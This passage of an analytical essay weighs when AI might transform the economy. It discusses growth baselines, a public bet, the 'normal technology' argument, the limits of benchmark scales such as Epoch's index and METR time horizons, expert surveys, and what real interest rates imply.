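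The chance that all five conditions hold is higher than the product of their probabilities, because the conditions are not independent. If each had a 70% chance, the product would be 17%, but AI that could automate research would probably also be good at much other work and attract a lot of investment. Each condition can also hold partly, and a partial failure might reduce growth from 20% to 12% rather than to 5%.

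### The 4 to 5% baseline and the bet

Growth would have to rise gradually from about 2% a year, so it would need to exceed Moll and Imas's baseline average of 4 to 5% in the later years. For example, if growth stayed at 2% for the first five years, doubling income in 15 years would require 6.1% a year for the remaining ten. Georgieva expects a much smaller change, with global growth rising by perhaps half a percentage point a year over the next decade. Moll and Imas's baseline is closer to the 5.4% in Anthropic's "substantial" scenario, which the Bennett School's article cites.

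If capital grew as fast as output and hours worked grew by 0.5% a year, the baseline would mean TFP growth of about 2.3 to 3%. The top of that range just reaches the 3% at which Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal would begin to call AI transformative.

Moll and Imas's main explanation for why people in the industry expect so much more is that insiders extrapolate from their immediate surroundings to the rest of the economy. This may well be true of programmers who have watched AI change their own work within a year. But economists could be doing the same with a century of data in which rich countries grew by about 2% a year, so the explanation doesn't show which side is right.

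Moll has bet money on whether AI will cause explosive growth. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (August 2026) records the terms. The fast-growth side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter through the end of 2033 is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Because the comparison is with the earlier peak, a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Only human beings count as population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems.

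The philosopher William MacAskill bet $10,000 against Moll's $40,000. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each bet $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho on the same terms. Imas is not part of the bet.

At these odds, each side breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20%. Someone who thought it 25% likely should take MacAskill's side, even though they would think they'd probably lose. The bet is also a poor test of the 4 to 5% baseline, because Moll would win even if income per person grew by 14% every year from 2027 to 2033 and ended at two and a half times its starting level.

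### Why adoption and institutions might set the pace

We can't work out from growth theory alone how long automation will take. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) conclude from the history of earlier technologies that AI's large economic effects will take decades. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep control of, and that it will spread through society as other tools have. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so the word doesn't mean minor. They present this view as the median outcome, which leaves some room for a faster one, but they give no probabilities.

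The argument separates four stages that people often treat as one. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates some of them with an example from law. Training a new language model is invention. Using it to build a better legal research tool is product development, which Narayanan and Kapoor call innovation. Adoption begins when law firms buy the tool and lawyers start using it.

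The last stage is institutional change. If research that once filled a week takes ten minutes, a law firm that bills by the hour needs another way to charge and another way to train junior lawyers, who used to learn by doing that research. It also has to decide who is responsible when the tool makes a mistake. Courts and professional bodies may need new rules. A better model can raise a benchmark score on the day it comes out, but these questions cannot be settled by improving the model alone. On this view, progress since 2022 is mostly evidence about invention, with some evidence about products.

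Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption and institutional change to determine how fast AI changes the economy, because both depend on people. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan pointed out that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. His main historical example is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Early adopters often replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts, which gained them little. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor to suit the flow of work. In the United States this took about four decades from the first power stations of the 1880s, although the motors had worked well long before then.

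Slow adoption can also hold back the technology. Narayanan argues that AI has finished learning from the internet and now needs to learn by doing, so developers can't improve their products until people use them. Self-driving cars took decades partly for this reason. Companies needed experience on real roads to make the cars safe, but cities wouldn't allow more of them on the roads until they were safe.

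*Lab vs. Life* contrasts this account with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation. The mathematical results of 2026 are evidence against the broadest version of Narayanan's claim. When a program can check the answers to problems, developers can train models on those problems without waiting for customers to use the models. The claim is much stronger for medicine or construction, where a developer often has to see what happens to a patient or a building.

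### What Narayanan and Kapoor now concede

The 2025 essay rejected "fast takeoff" scenarios and called superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, incoherent. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give more weight to rapid progress. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They announce a research organisation, STABL, that will try to measure how close AI is to doing this. In their first tests, agents could not yet do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced.

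They also call advanced AI "transformative", but the 2025 essay already used that word for electricity, so this is less of a concession than it seems. They still think human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than capabilities will.

Kapoor and colleagues say that AI may speed up drug discovery, but that new drugs will still have to go through clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and safety risks. They also ask whether regulators could make testing faster, perhaps by allowing more of it in computer simulation. This possibility makes the forecast of slow change less certain, because some of the delay comes from biology but some comes from rules that governments can change when the benefits are large enough.

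Some critics accept much of the argument but object to calling AI "normal technology". *AI is not normal technology* grants that adoption is slow, especially where safety matters, but argues that AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* reads Narayanan's comments as allowing AGI, or something very like it, to arrive gradually over the next few decades. If that reading is right, transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense could still arrive, but later than people in the industry expect.

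### Whether AI can speed up its own adoption

The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI can do some of the work of adopting AI. A language model can describe how a firm's departments work, write the software that connects its old systems and teach employees to use the result, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it. Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, expects AI to show up in productivity figures within five to eight years, compared with fifteen for computers. Messer runs an AI company and says its customers see fixes take effect in weeks instead of years. But the article gives no data to check this against, so its argument is stronger than its evidence.

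Even if Messer is right about the timing, the gain might be modest. According to the Bennett School's article, the spread of broadband added about one percentage point to American growth in the late 1990s. A gain of that size would not be transformative even if it arrived ten years sooner. AI also cannot do all the work of adoption, because regulators, insurers and employees have to agree to the change, which takes time.

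New firms might avoid some of this delay. A company that starts with AI has no old departments to reorganise and can take customers from slower rivals. The effect depends on how fast such firms grow. If they began with 0.5% of an industry's sales, they would pass half the market in under seven years by doubling their share every year, but doubling it every two years would take them more than thirteen, which is most of Moll and Imas's forecast period.

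This reply also rests mostly on argument rather than evidence so far, and it is strongest for industries that anyone may enter. Kapoor and colleagues give examples of barriers that new firms also face, including bans on legal advice from AI and resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

The strongest reply to Moll and Imas is that AI workers need less retraining than people do. A profession has to teach a new method to its members one at a time, while a developer can train a model once and run as many copies as its computers allow. Every customer can then have the new skill on the day of release, and AI companies already release models this way. But this advantage applies much more to general skills than to knowledge of a particular workplace, and even Patel, who expects rapid transformation, grants that current models are weak at learning on the job. Until that improves,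 someone in each firm has to supply the workplace knowledge that models lack.

Countries catching up with richer ones provide better evidence that whole economies can reorganise quickly. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about explosive growth, Tamay Besiroglu points out that double-digit growth has occurred many times in such countries. Workers, firms and governments there changed fast enough to sustain it. But they could copy machines and methods that richer countries had already learned to use. No country has yet worked out how to run an economy built around AI, so there is no example to copy. AI might help to work that out, but its success at proving theorems is only weak evidence that it can.

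## The case that test scores cannot measure the distance

Forecasters who expect transformation soon and those who expect it late mostly agree that models are improving quickly. Gregory Lewis, who wrote *General capability* (2026) as a contractor for the research group Forethought, argues that nobody has a scale for measuring how quickly. He accepts that tests can usually show which of two models is better, but argues that they don't show how much better. If he is right, scores can't show how near AI is to transforming the economy, because that also requires measuring a distance.

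### Rankings and distances

An ordinal scale only puts things in order, like finishing places in a race. An interval scale also has equal steps, so going from 20°C to 30°C is the same increase as going from 30°C to 40°C. Claims about how fast models are improving need an interval scale, and a claim that one model is "twice as capable" as another also needs a true zero.

Equal steps in test marks need not be equal steps in ability. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but nobody would conclude that they are 50% better. Lewis points out that we have to infer the ability the test targets from the score, and then infer whatever we care about from that ability. Rough inferences can still give the right ranking, but both must be almost exact to measure the distance between two scorers.

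Suppose three invented models, Ash, Birch and Cedar, come out a year apart and take the same test. We could plot the share of answers they get right ($p$), the ratio of right to wrong answers ($p/(1-p)$), or the natural logarithm of that ratio (the log-odds).

| | Share right | Right answers per wrong one | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| Birch | 80% | 4 | 1.39 |
| Cedar | 94% | 16 | 2.77 |
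| Gain from Ash to Birch | 30 points | 3 | 1.39 |
| Gain from Birch to Cedar | 14 points | 12 | 1.39 |
| Progress appears to be | stalling | accelerating | steady |

All three columns are correct and rank the models in the same order. Which one is most useful depends on the job. Lewis suggests that for an autopilot, removing the last few errors may be almost all that matters, which favours the middle column. For scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero might be transformative, so most of the value could have arrived before Ash.

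The same thing happens with real models. The evaluation group METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that the model should complete half the time. Lewis notes that this rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6. If time horizon were linear in ability, that single update would be a bigger advance than all previous AI progress combined. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the same update raised Claude's score from 150 to 155, compared with 126 for GPT-4. The two measures can be consistent, because when Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. Steady gains on the index would then correspond to exponential growth in the time horizon.

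### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The index is the most serious attempt to answer this objection. Any single test is useful only for a while. On MMLU, for example, leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and about 6.5% of the questions contain errors (Lee 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). Tracking progress for longer requires linking easy tests to hard ones.

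Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, do this with a method that educational testers use to compare pupils who sat different exams. They assume that model $m$ will get the following score on benchmark $b$:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is a slope that determines how sharply the benchmark separates models. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best match all the known scores.

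Models that took both tests link the two. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy test and a new one scores 50% on a hard test, and neither took the other's test. A third model took both, scoring 80% on the easy one and 20% on the hard one. If both slopes are 0.1, the third model is about 14 points above the easy test and 14 below the hard one. The tests are therefore about 28 points apart, and so are the old and new models.

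Slopes vary a lot in practice. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. A model needs to gain about 35 points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, but only about 13 points for the same rise on the puzzle test ARC-AGI.

Epoch AI's index uses 41 benchmarks, according to its *Overview*. The zero and the size of a point are arbitrary, so Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In data from September, the best available score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Globaia, a site that charts the index, lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November.

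### What the index assumes

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear and says a 10-point jump should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on it. That claim depends on two assumptions.

The first assumption is that one number can describe a model's ability. This holds fairly well, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. But Ho and colleagues found some consistent exceptions. Claude models did better than predicted at repairing software and worse than predicted on a test involving images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite.

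The second is that every benchmark's scores follow the same S-shaped curve, only shifted or stretched. Ho and colleagues also tried straight lines that flatten at 0% and 100%. These fit equally well, so the data don't show which shape is right. Lewis considers this a minor problem on its own, because changing the curve leaves the broad picture much the same.

The larger problem is that benchmarks change along with the models, because people design new tests to distinguish between current models. If the new tests separate models more sharply than the old ones, a small improvement in ability produces a large rise in scores. Statistical methods can correct for this only by assuming that the curve relating ability to score has the same shape for every test. Lewis argues that without this assumption, the scores can only rank the models.

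The best-known claim about speed comes from Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which found that progress on three of four measures, including the index and METR's time horizon, sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. But many new benchmarks appeared around then too, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones. Part of the measured acceleration may therefore come from giving reasoning tests to reasoning models, and Lewis suspects that METR's measure has a similar flaw. Lewis admits this is far from conclusive, since the tests could be sharper and progress could also be faster.

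The method can also find accelerations that never happened. When Ho and colleagues simulated histories of steady progress, their detector still reported an acceleration in 38% of them on average. For its 2026 report, Epoch instead checked how well each curve predicted later models, so the 38% doesn't apply directly to that report.

Using only tests with identical slopes would avoid the problem of changing curves. Statisticians call this the Rasch model, and the Stanford textbook *AI Measurement Science* discusses its special status in measurement. Each one-unit gain on a Rasch scale multiplies a language model's odds of answering correctly by about 2.7 on every question, so the units are equal. But they measure only the ability to answer test questions, and how that ability relates to useful work is as uncertain as before.

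### Measuring loss instead

Developers could avoid test questions by measuring loss, which is how badly a model predicts text. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed this as a shared measure in November 2026. The loss figures show a sharper acceleration than the index does. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

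Epoch's index showed nothing similar in the first half of 2026, when the best scores stayed close to the straight line they had followed since 2024. Claude Fable 5.2's November score is about six points above that line, but still within the range Epoch had predicted, near the top. The two series cover different models, so both could be accurate, but they support opposite conclusions about whether AI progress sped up sevenfold in 2026.

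Loss and the index can rank models differently. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. In figures from Jared Kaplan's post, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces, GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 on Anthropic's version of the index, compared with 149 for o3. This is unsurprising, because o3 is a reasoning model and loss doesn't reflect the training that made it one, but it shows that a ranking is useful only to the extent that the measure matches the ability in question.

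### Training towards tests, and choosing tests that are easy to mark

Even if tests measured performance on a perfect interval scale, scores might rise faster than general ability. Developers know which benchmarks customers and journalists watch, and can train their models on similar tasks.

Ho and colleagues tested whether models do better on benchmarks for which leading developers had published their own results than on other benchmarks. Models did slightly better on the first group, by an amount equal to two or three months of normal progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks produced gaps at least that large about a fifth of the time, so the difference may be chance. This is decent evidence against crude cheating on a few famous tests. But because the study compares tests only with other tests, it would not detect training that makes models better at test-like tasks of every kind, which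 would raise both groups of scores together.

Test-like tasks also differ from most paid work. Lee observes that benchmarks consist of well-defined, self-contained tasks whose results are easy to check. In a workplace, tasks depend on other tasks and other people, goals change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether a job was done well. For example, a benchmark task can be to repair a fault in a program, but a programmer at work may first have to find out which of several faults matter to the customer, and whether the customer needs the program at all. Benchmarks built from paid work can narrow this gap, but someone still has to turn the work into tasks that can be marked.

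These two problems make each other worse. Most benchmarks, like reinforcement learning, need tasks that a program can score easily, so they tend to cover the work at which models are improving fastest. Epoch warns that the acceleration it found was concentrated in mathematics and programming and may not extend to work that is harder to check. WeirdML was the only measure that showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on those conditions in training. However, Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a change.

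### Thresholds

The best reply to Lewis is that many forecasts don't need distances, only a ranking. An employer wants to know whether a model is good enough to do a job, and doesn't need to know that it is 1.4 times as capable as the last one. If a model that scores 170 can do the job, models that score higher probably can too.

Forecasters can predict when models will reach a given score if the pattern in past scores continues, even if equal gains in score don't reflect equal gains in ability. When Ho and colleagues extended the trend forward from September 2024, they slightly underestimated the following year's models.

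The hard part of forecasting from test scores is knowing which score would be enough for economic transformation. Lewis notes that Cotra, Davidson and Aschenbrenner all forecast from computation in a similar way, by choosing an amount that would suffice for transformation and extending the trend to it. The connection between the measure and the economy then depends entirely on the choice of threshold.

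An error in the threshold might not matter much if progress is fast. At 14 points a year, raising the required score on Epoch's index from 180 to 220 delays the forecast date by less than three years. This is a strength of such forecasts, because people can be very unsure what transformation requires and still expect it soon. But it holds only if a high enough score would be sufficient. If the missing ability is something the benchmarks barely test, such as learning a particular workplace over several months, models could pass 220 without having it.

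### Money as a scale

Lewis thinks economic measures are the least bad option. A dollar is the same unit at every point on the scale, and the amount customers will pay for a better model shows how much they value the improvement. Output and employment are even better measures because economists define transformation by its effect on the economy, so using them avoids an uncertain inference from the measure to transformation itself.

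Revenue is also a flawed measure. Developers may sell below cost, or sell to companies in which they have invested. Epoch AI estimates that AI is getting 13 times cheaper each year, so revenue could stay flat while use grew 13-fold. Revenue is also no safer to extrapolate than a test score. One commenter on Lewis's essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* calculated that, on current trends, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of world output in about three years.

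Economic measures also arrive late, as Kokotajlo warned, so they are better for checking whether a transformation has begun than for predicting one.

### Speed and direction

Lewis's objection defeats most precise claims about the speed of progress. Even if the index has risen more than twice as fast since 2024, ability may not have. The objection applies equally to sceptics who conclude that AI has stopped improving because scores flatten near 100%. It allows only rough comparisons, since Lewis accepts that people can sometimes tell a large gap from a small one without a proper scale. For example, they can judge that the United States is much closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is.

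Claims about the direction of progress are much safer than claims about the distance left. The best models of 2026 outperform GPT-4 on a wide range of tests, and no choice of axis can reverse that. Some of the strongest evidence doesn't need an axis, such as whether models can prove an open theorem, which they could not do in 2022. People who expect transformation soon can therefore still claim that models have gained broad ability, but they can't use the slope of a chart to show how much ability is still missing. The objection doesn't favour a late date either, because the remaining distance could as easily be shorter than the charts suggest as longer.

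## Where expert forecasts part

If test scores can't show how much ability AI still lacks, forecasters have to rely on judgment about both how capable AI will become and what capable AI would do to the economy. Most growth forecasts combine the two judgments into one number, so a low forecast could reflect doubts about either. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked people about each separately in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

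### A survey that separates ability from growth

The respondents were 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the American public. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026, and the survey took them eight hours on average.

Karger and colleagues described three levels of ability that AI might reach by the end of 2030:

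- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It does years of research in months or days, surpasses paralegals and all freelance software engineers, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory.

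AI counted as having an ability only if it could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people. The scenarios did not specify how widely people would use that ability.

Respondents gave each scenario a probability and forecast US growth under each one. They also gave an overall forecast that didn't assume any scenario. On average, economists thought moderate or rapid progress was 61% likely (47% moderate, 14% rapid). Yet their median overall forecast was growth of 2.5% a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s, barely above the recent 2.4%.

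| Group | Median chance of rapid progress | Growth in 2045–49, overall forecast | Growth in 2045–49 if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 15% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 10% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 19% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The median economist expects growth of only 3.5%, about the US rate in the 1990s, even if AI fits the rapid scenario and so comes close to Karnofsky's standard of doing most jobs unaided at human cost. The economists' median forecast for TFP growth in that scenario is 2.5%, just short of the 3% at which Brynjolfsson and colleagues would start to call AI transformative. Many economists evidently think that AI could have transformative abilities without transforming the economy.

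The GDP figure slightly understates the change the forecasters expect. If AI progress is rapid, they think the share of adults working or looking for work will fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050, while labour productivity grows by 4% a year, twice its recent rate. They are also very unsure. Their typical 80% range for growth in the late 2040s runs from 1% to 7%, but even the top of that range is below the 10 to 15% that Amodei has suggested.

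### Why capable AI adds so little to their forecasts

The economists' most common reason was slow and uneven adoption, and many compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, lists several others. Power plants and data centres take years to build. An ageing population, trade wars and lower immigration could offset some of the gains, and mass departures from work or social unrest could reduce output. This is largely Narayanan and Kapoor's argument again. The survey shows that many economists find it persuasive, but it isn't new evidence that the argument is right.

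Some of the gap between these forecasts and those of AI executives may come from the survey itself. The forecasting page displayed historical data prominently, which may have pulled answers towards past growth. The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so respondents would choose it whether they expected AI slightly better than people or superintelligence. Respondents who departed from the scenario's description usually assumed slower progress in robotics, which would leave people doing much of the physical work.

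The sample may matter too. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts and ended up with 121, only 27 of whom worked in the AI industry. Those who spent a day answering may differ from those who didn't. But when the researchers adjusted the economists' answers for experience and region, the results changed little.

### Splitting up the disagreement

To find out what economists disagree about, Karger and colleagues measured the variance of their growth forecasts, which is the average squared distance from the mean. They first turned each economist's low, middle and high forecasts into a full probability distribution, then combined slow and moderate progress into a single "not rapid" scenario alongside the rapid one.

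Imagine drawing a growth figure from the pooled forecasts. You pick an economist at random, pick a scenario using that economist's probabilities, and then draw a growth rate from what that economist expects in that scenario. Repeated draws will differ for four reasons:

| Source of variation in economists' growth forecasts | Share for 2030 | Share for 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist is unsure how fast the economy would grow in a given scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
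| Economists disagree about growth in a given scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist is unsure which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Economists disagree about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the variation in economists' growth forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty rather than from disagreement between economists. About 98% of the disagreement is about how AI of a given ability would affect growth, and about 2% is about how capable AI will be.

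The last share is so small partly because of how the calculation works. It depends on

$$\Delta^2 \times \text{Var}(p_i)$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in expected growth between the two scenarios and $p_i$ is economist $i$'s probability of rapid progress. The published figures imply that $\Delta$ is only about one percentage point for 2030. With so small a gap, disagreement about AI's progress can hardly affect growth forecasts. Even if 14% of the economists had been certain of rapid progress and the rest certain it would not happen, this share would have risen only to about 5%.

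In an invented example from the paper, two forecasters expect growth of 8% and 6% if AI progress is rapid, and about 2% otherwise. They put the chance of rapid progress at 40% and 10%, respectively. Their disagreement about AI's progress accounts for 11% of the variance, and their disagreement about growth within a scenario for only 3%. The pace of progress would therefore be the more important question among people who think very capable AI would bring very fast growth, but the survey shows that most economists don't think it would.

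Two choices in the method might have exaggerated the result. Karger and colleagues merged slow and moderate progress, so disagreement about which is likelier counts as disagreement about economics. This probably matters little, because the median growth forecasts for the two are only 0.6 points apart. The researchers also capped growth at 10% so that a few extreme forecasts would not dominate the variance. That is reasonable for studying typical economists, but it reduces the influence of those who expect explosive growth. A further problem affects the 2050 figures, because the scenarios specify AI's abilities only in 2030. Economists who disagree about growth in the 2040s may partly disagree about how much AI will improve after 2030.

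### Cunningham's opposite reading

The economist Tom Cunningham came to the opposite conclusion, writing that "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Karger and colleagues quote this sentence and dispute it. Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists published estimates of how much AI will add to yearly growth, from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. The lowest comes from Daron Acemoglu, who assumed that AI would profitably affect under 5% of tasks within ten years. Korinek and Donghyun Suh got growth of 18% a year by assuming that AI could automate all work within twenty years. These assumptions about AI are so different that the forecasts would differ even if the forecasters agreed on all the economics.

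Both conclusions can be right because they come from different comparisons. Cunningham compared models whose builders had made different assumptions about AI. Karger and colleagues gave everyone the same assumptions and found that the forecasts still differed. A model's output can also differ from its builder's own forecast. Epoch AI's model produces 30% annual growth with its default settings, but Cunningham quotes its lead author, Ege Erdil, as saying he doesn't personally predict this for the United States over the next ten years.

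The survey is the better guide to the gap between economists' and AI executives' forecasts, because most of that gap remains when economists assume rapid AI progress. Some of the gap could still come from disagreement about how far AI will advance, if the executives expect progress well beyond the survey's rapid scenario.

### What has changed since the survey

Respondents answered before the Navier–Stokes proof and the other results of late 2026. Patel, whose predicted date for superintelligence moved much closer in November, says the change took only three months. Economists may have changed their minds about AI's abilities too.

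A second survey suggests that expecting faster AI progress might not raise economists' growth forecasts much. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys experts, asked shortened versions of the same questions in February 2026. Its median economist put the chance of rapid progress at 20%, twice as high as in the main survey. But the median overall growth forecast for the late 2020s was still 2.5%, and the forecast assuming rapid progress was 3.0%, slightly below the main survey's 3.3%. Because the two surveys asked different people, the higher probability may not reflect a change of opinion.

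This panel also answered before the mathematical results. If economists still expect rapid progress to add about one percentage point to growth, raising the average probability they give it from 14% to 60% would add only about half a point to their overall forecast. The new theorems would change that forecast substantially only if they also led economists to expect larger economic effects from capable AI.

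### What interest rates imply

Survey respondents lose nothing if they are wrong. Moll's bet puts money behind a forecast but involves only a few people, while bond prices reflect the decisions of very many investors. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that a transformation expected soon should already show up in real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates.

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them more. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. The authors' later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), develops the argument with standard financial theory, in which the real rate is roughly

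$$r = \rho + \gamma g + m$$

Here $\rho$ measures impatience, $g$ is expected growth in consumption, $m$ is the yearly chance of extinction, and $\gamma$ measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. If $\rho$ is 1% and $\gamma$ is 1, ordinary growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 10% gives 11%.

A mere chance of transformation has a much smaller effect. Suppose investors expect 2% growth but see a 20% chance that consumption will rise tenfold within ten years. With the same $\gamma$, the ten-year real rate should be about 2 percentage points higher than without that chance. If they see a 50% chance, the rate should be about 6 points higher.

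When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument, 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly underestimating it.

Real rates have since risen a great deal. In early December, ten-year US government bonds whose payments rise with prices yielded 2.95% above inflation (Lange, 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*). Robertson (2026) had already described inflation-adjusted borrowing costs in major economies as the highest in more than a decade in August, in *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*.

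Expectations of transformation need not explain the whole increase in interest rates. Robertson links it to bond sales by governments and AI companies. Heavy borrowing to build data centres can raise rates today even if nobody expects much higher incomes in 2040. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits instead, because long-term yields barely moved when AI shares fell sharply in early November. One week is thin evidence, but it counts against the idea that AI investment explains most of the rise. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) describe how US central bank policymakers have also debated AI's effect on rates.

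The response of bond yields to AI news is a more direct test. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi examined US bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks, whereas we would expect them to rise if each release had made investors think a transformation was closer. In a simple version of the theory, the fall means investors lowered their growth expectations. The bond manager PIMCO likewise sees no consistent evidence that rates have risen in response to AI.

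However, *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* offers another explanation for the falling yields. Faster growth would make it easier for the government to pay its debts, so investors who became slightly more hopeful about AI might accept a lower return on government bonds. If so, good news about AI could raise or lower yields, which makes yields much less useful as a forecast.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that economic growth "is not really one thing". The theory that AI would raise rates assumes that an extra dollar matters less to people once they are rich. But if AI let people buy something entirely new, such as an extra decade of healthy life, they might want to save more for it, and rates could fall.

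A real yield of 2.95% is close to what the formula gives for ordinary growth, so ordinary growth alone could explain it. The yield doesn't rule out a 20% chance of transformation, though, because nobody knows what the rate would be without AI. If the theory is roughly right, the yield shows that investors as a group put the chance of a tenfold rise in consumption within ten years below 50%.

### Erdil's estimates

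Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, is between the economists in the survey and people who expect transformation within a few years. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a debate with Kokotajlo, he gave about a 20% chance that AI will become better than any human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI. His median date for full automation is 2040.

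Kokotajlo puts the chance of such an explosion before 2029 at more than 50%. He and Erdil differ mainly over whether better software could keep the loop going for long with a fixed supply of chips. Erdil thinks the evidence that it could is too weak to justify high confidence. Unlike the economists in the survey, the two agree that such AI would transform the world, so their disagreement is mostly about AI, as Cunningham would expect.

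The gap between them is also smaller than it looks, because evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 would bring Erdil to 50%. Erdil predicts that AI in 2027 will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year, so 2027 will be a much harder test of his forecast than of Erdil's.

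## What longer software tasks show

Employers pay for finished projects more often than for answers to exam questions, so the length of project an AI agent can finish seems more closely related to economic value than most test scores. The best-known measure of this is METR's time horizon, the length of software task that a model is predicted to complete about half the time. Task length is the time a human expert would need, though the model may take only a few minutes.

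Hours of human work are easier to understand than points on Epoch's index, although equal steps in human time may not be equal steps in ability. Forecasters can also extend the trend in time horizons to estimate when models will be able to complete longer projects.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, using 170 tasks in programming, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. Choosing which of four files is a shell script takes a person about three seconds. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and making a program for testing stock trades run thirty times faster takes eight hours. The method has four steps:

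1. **Time people.** Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one very slow attempt doesn't dominate. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours, for example, is two hours.
2. **Run the model.** The model attempts each task about eight times (six in METR's later work), and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
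3. **Fit a curve.** A computer finds the S-shaped curve that best relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of human time.
4. **Read off the horizon.** The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

The curve has the form

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ determines how sharply success falls each time the task doubles in length.

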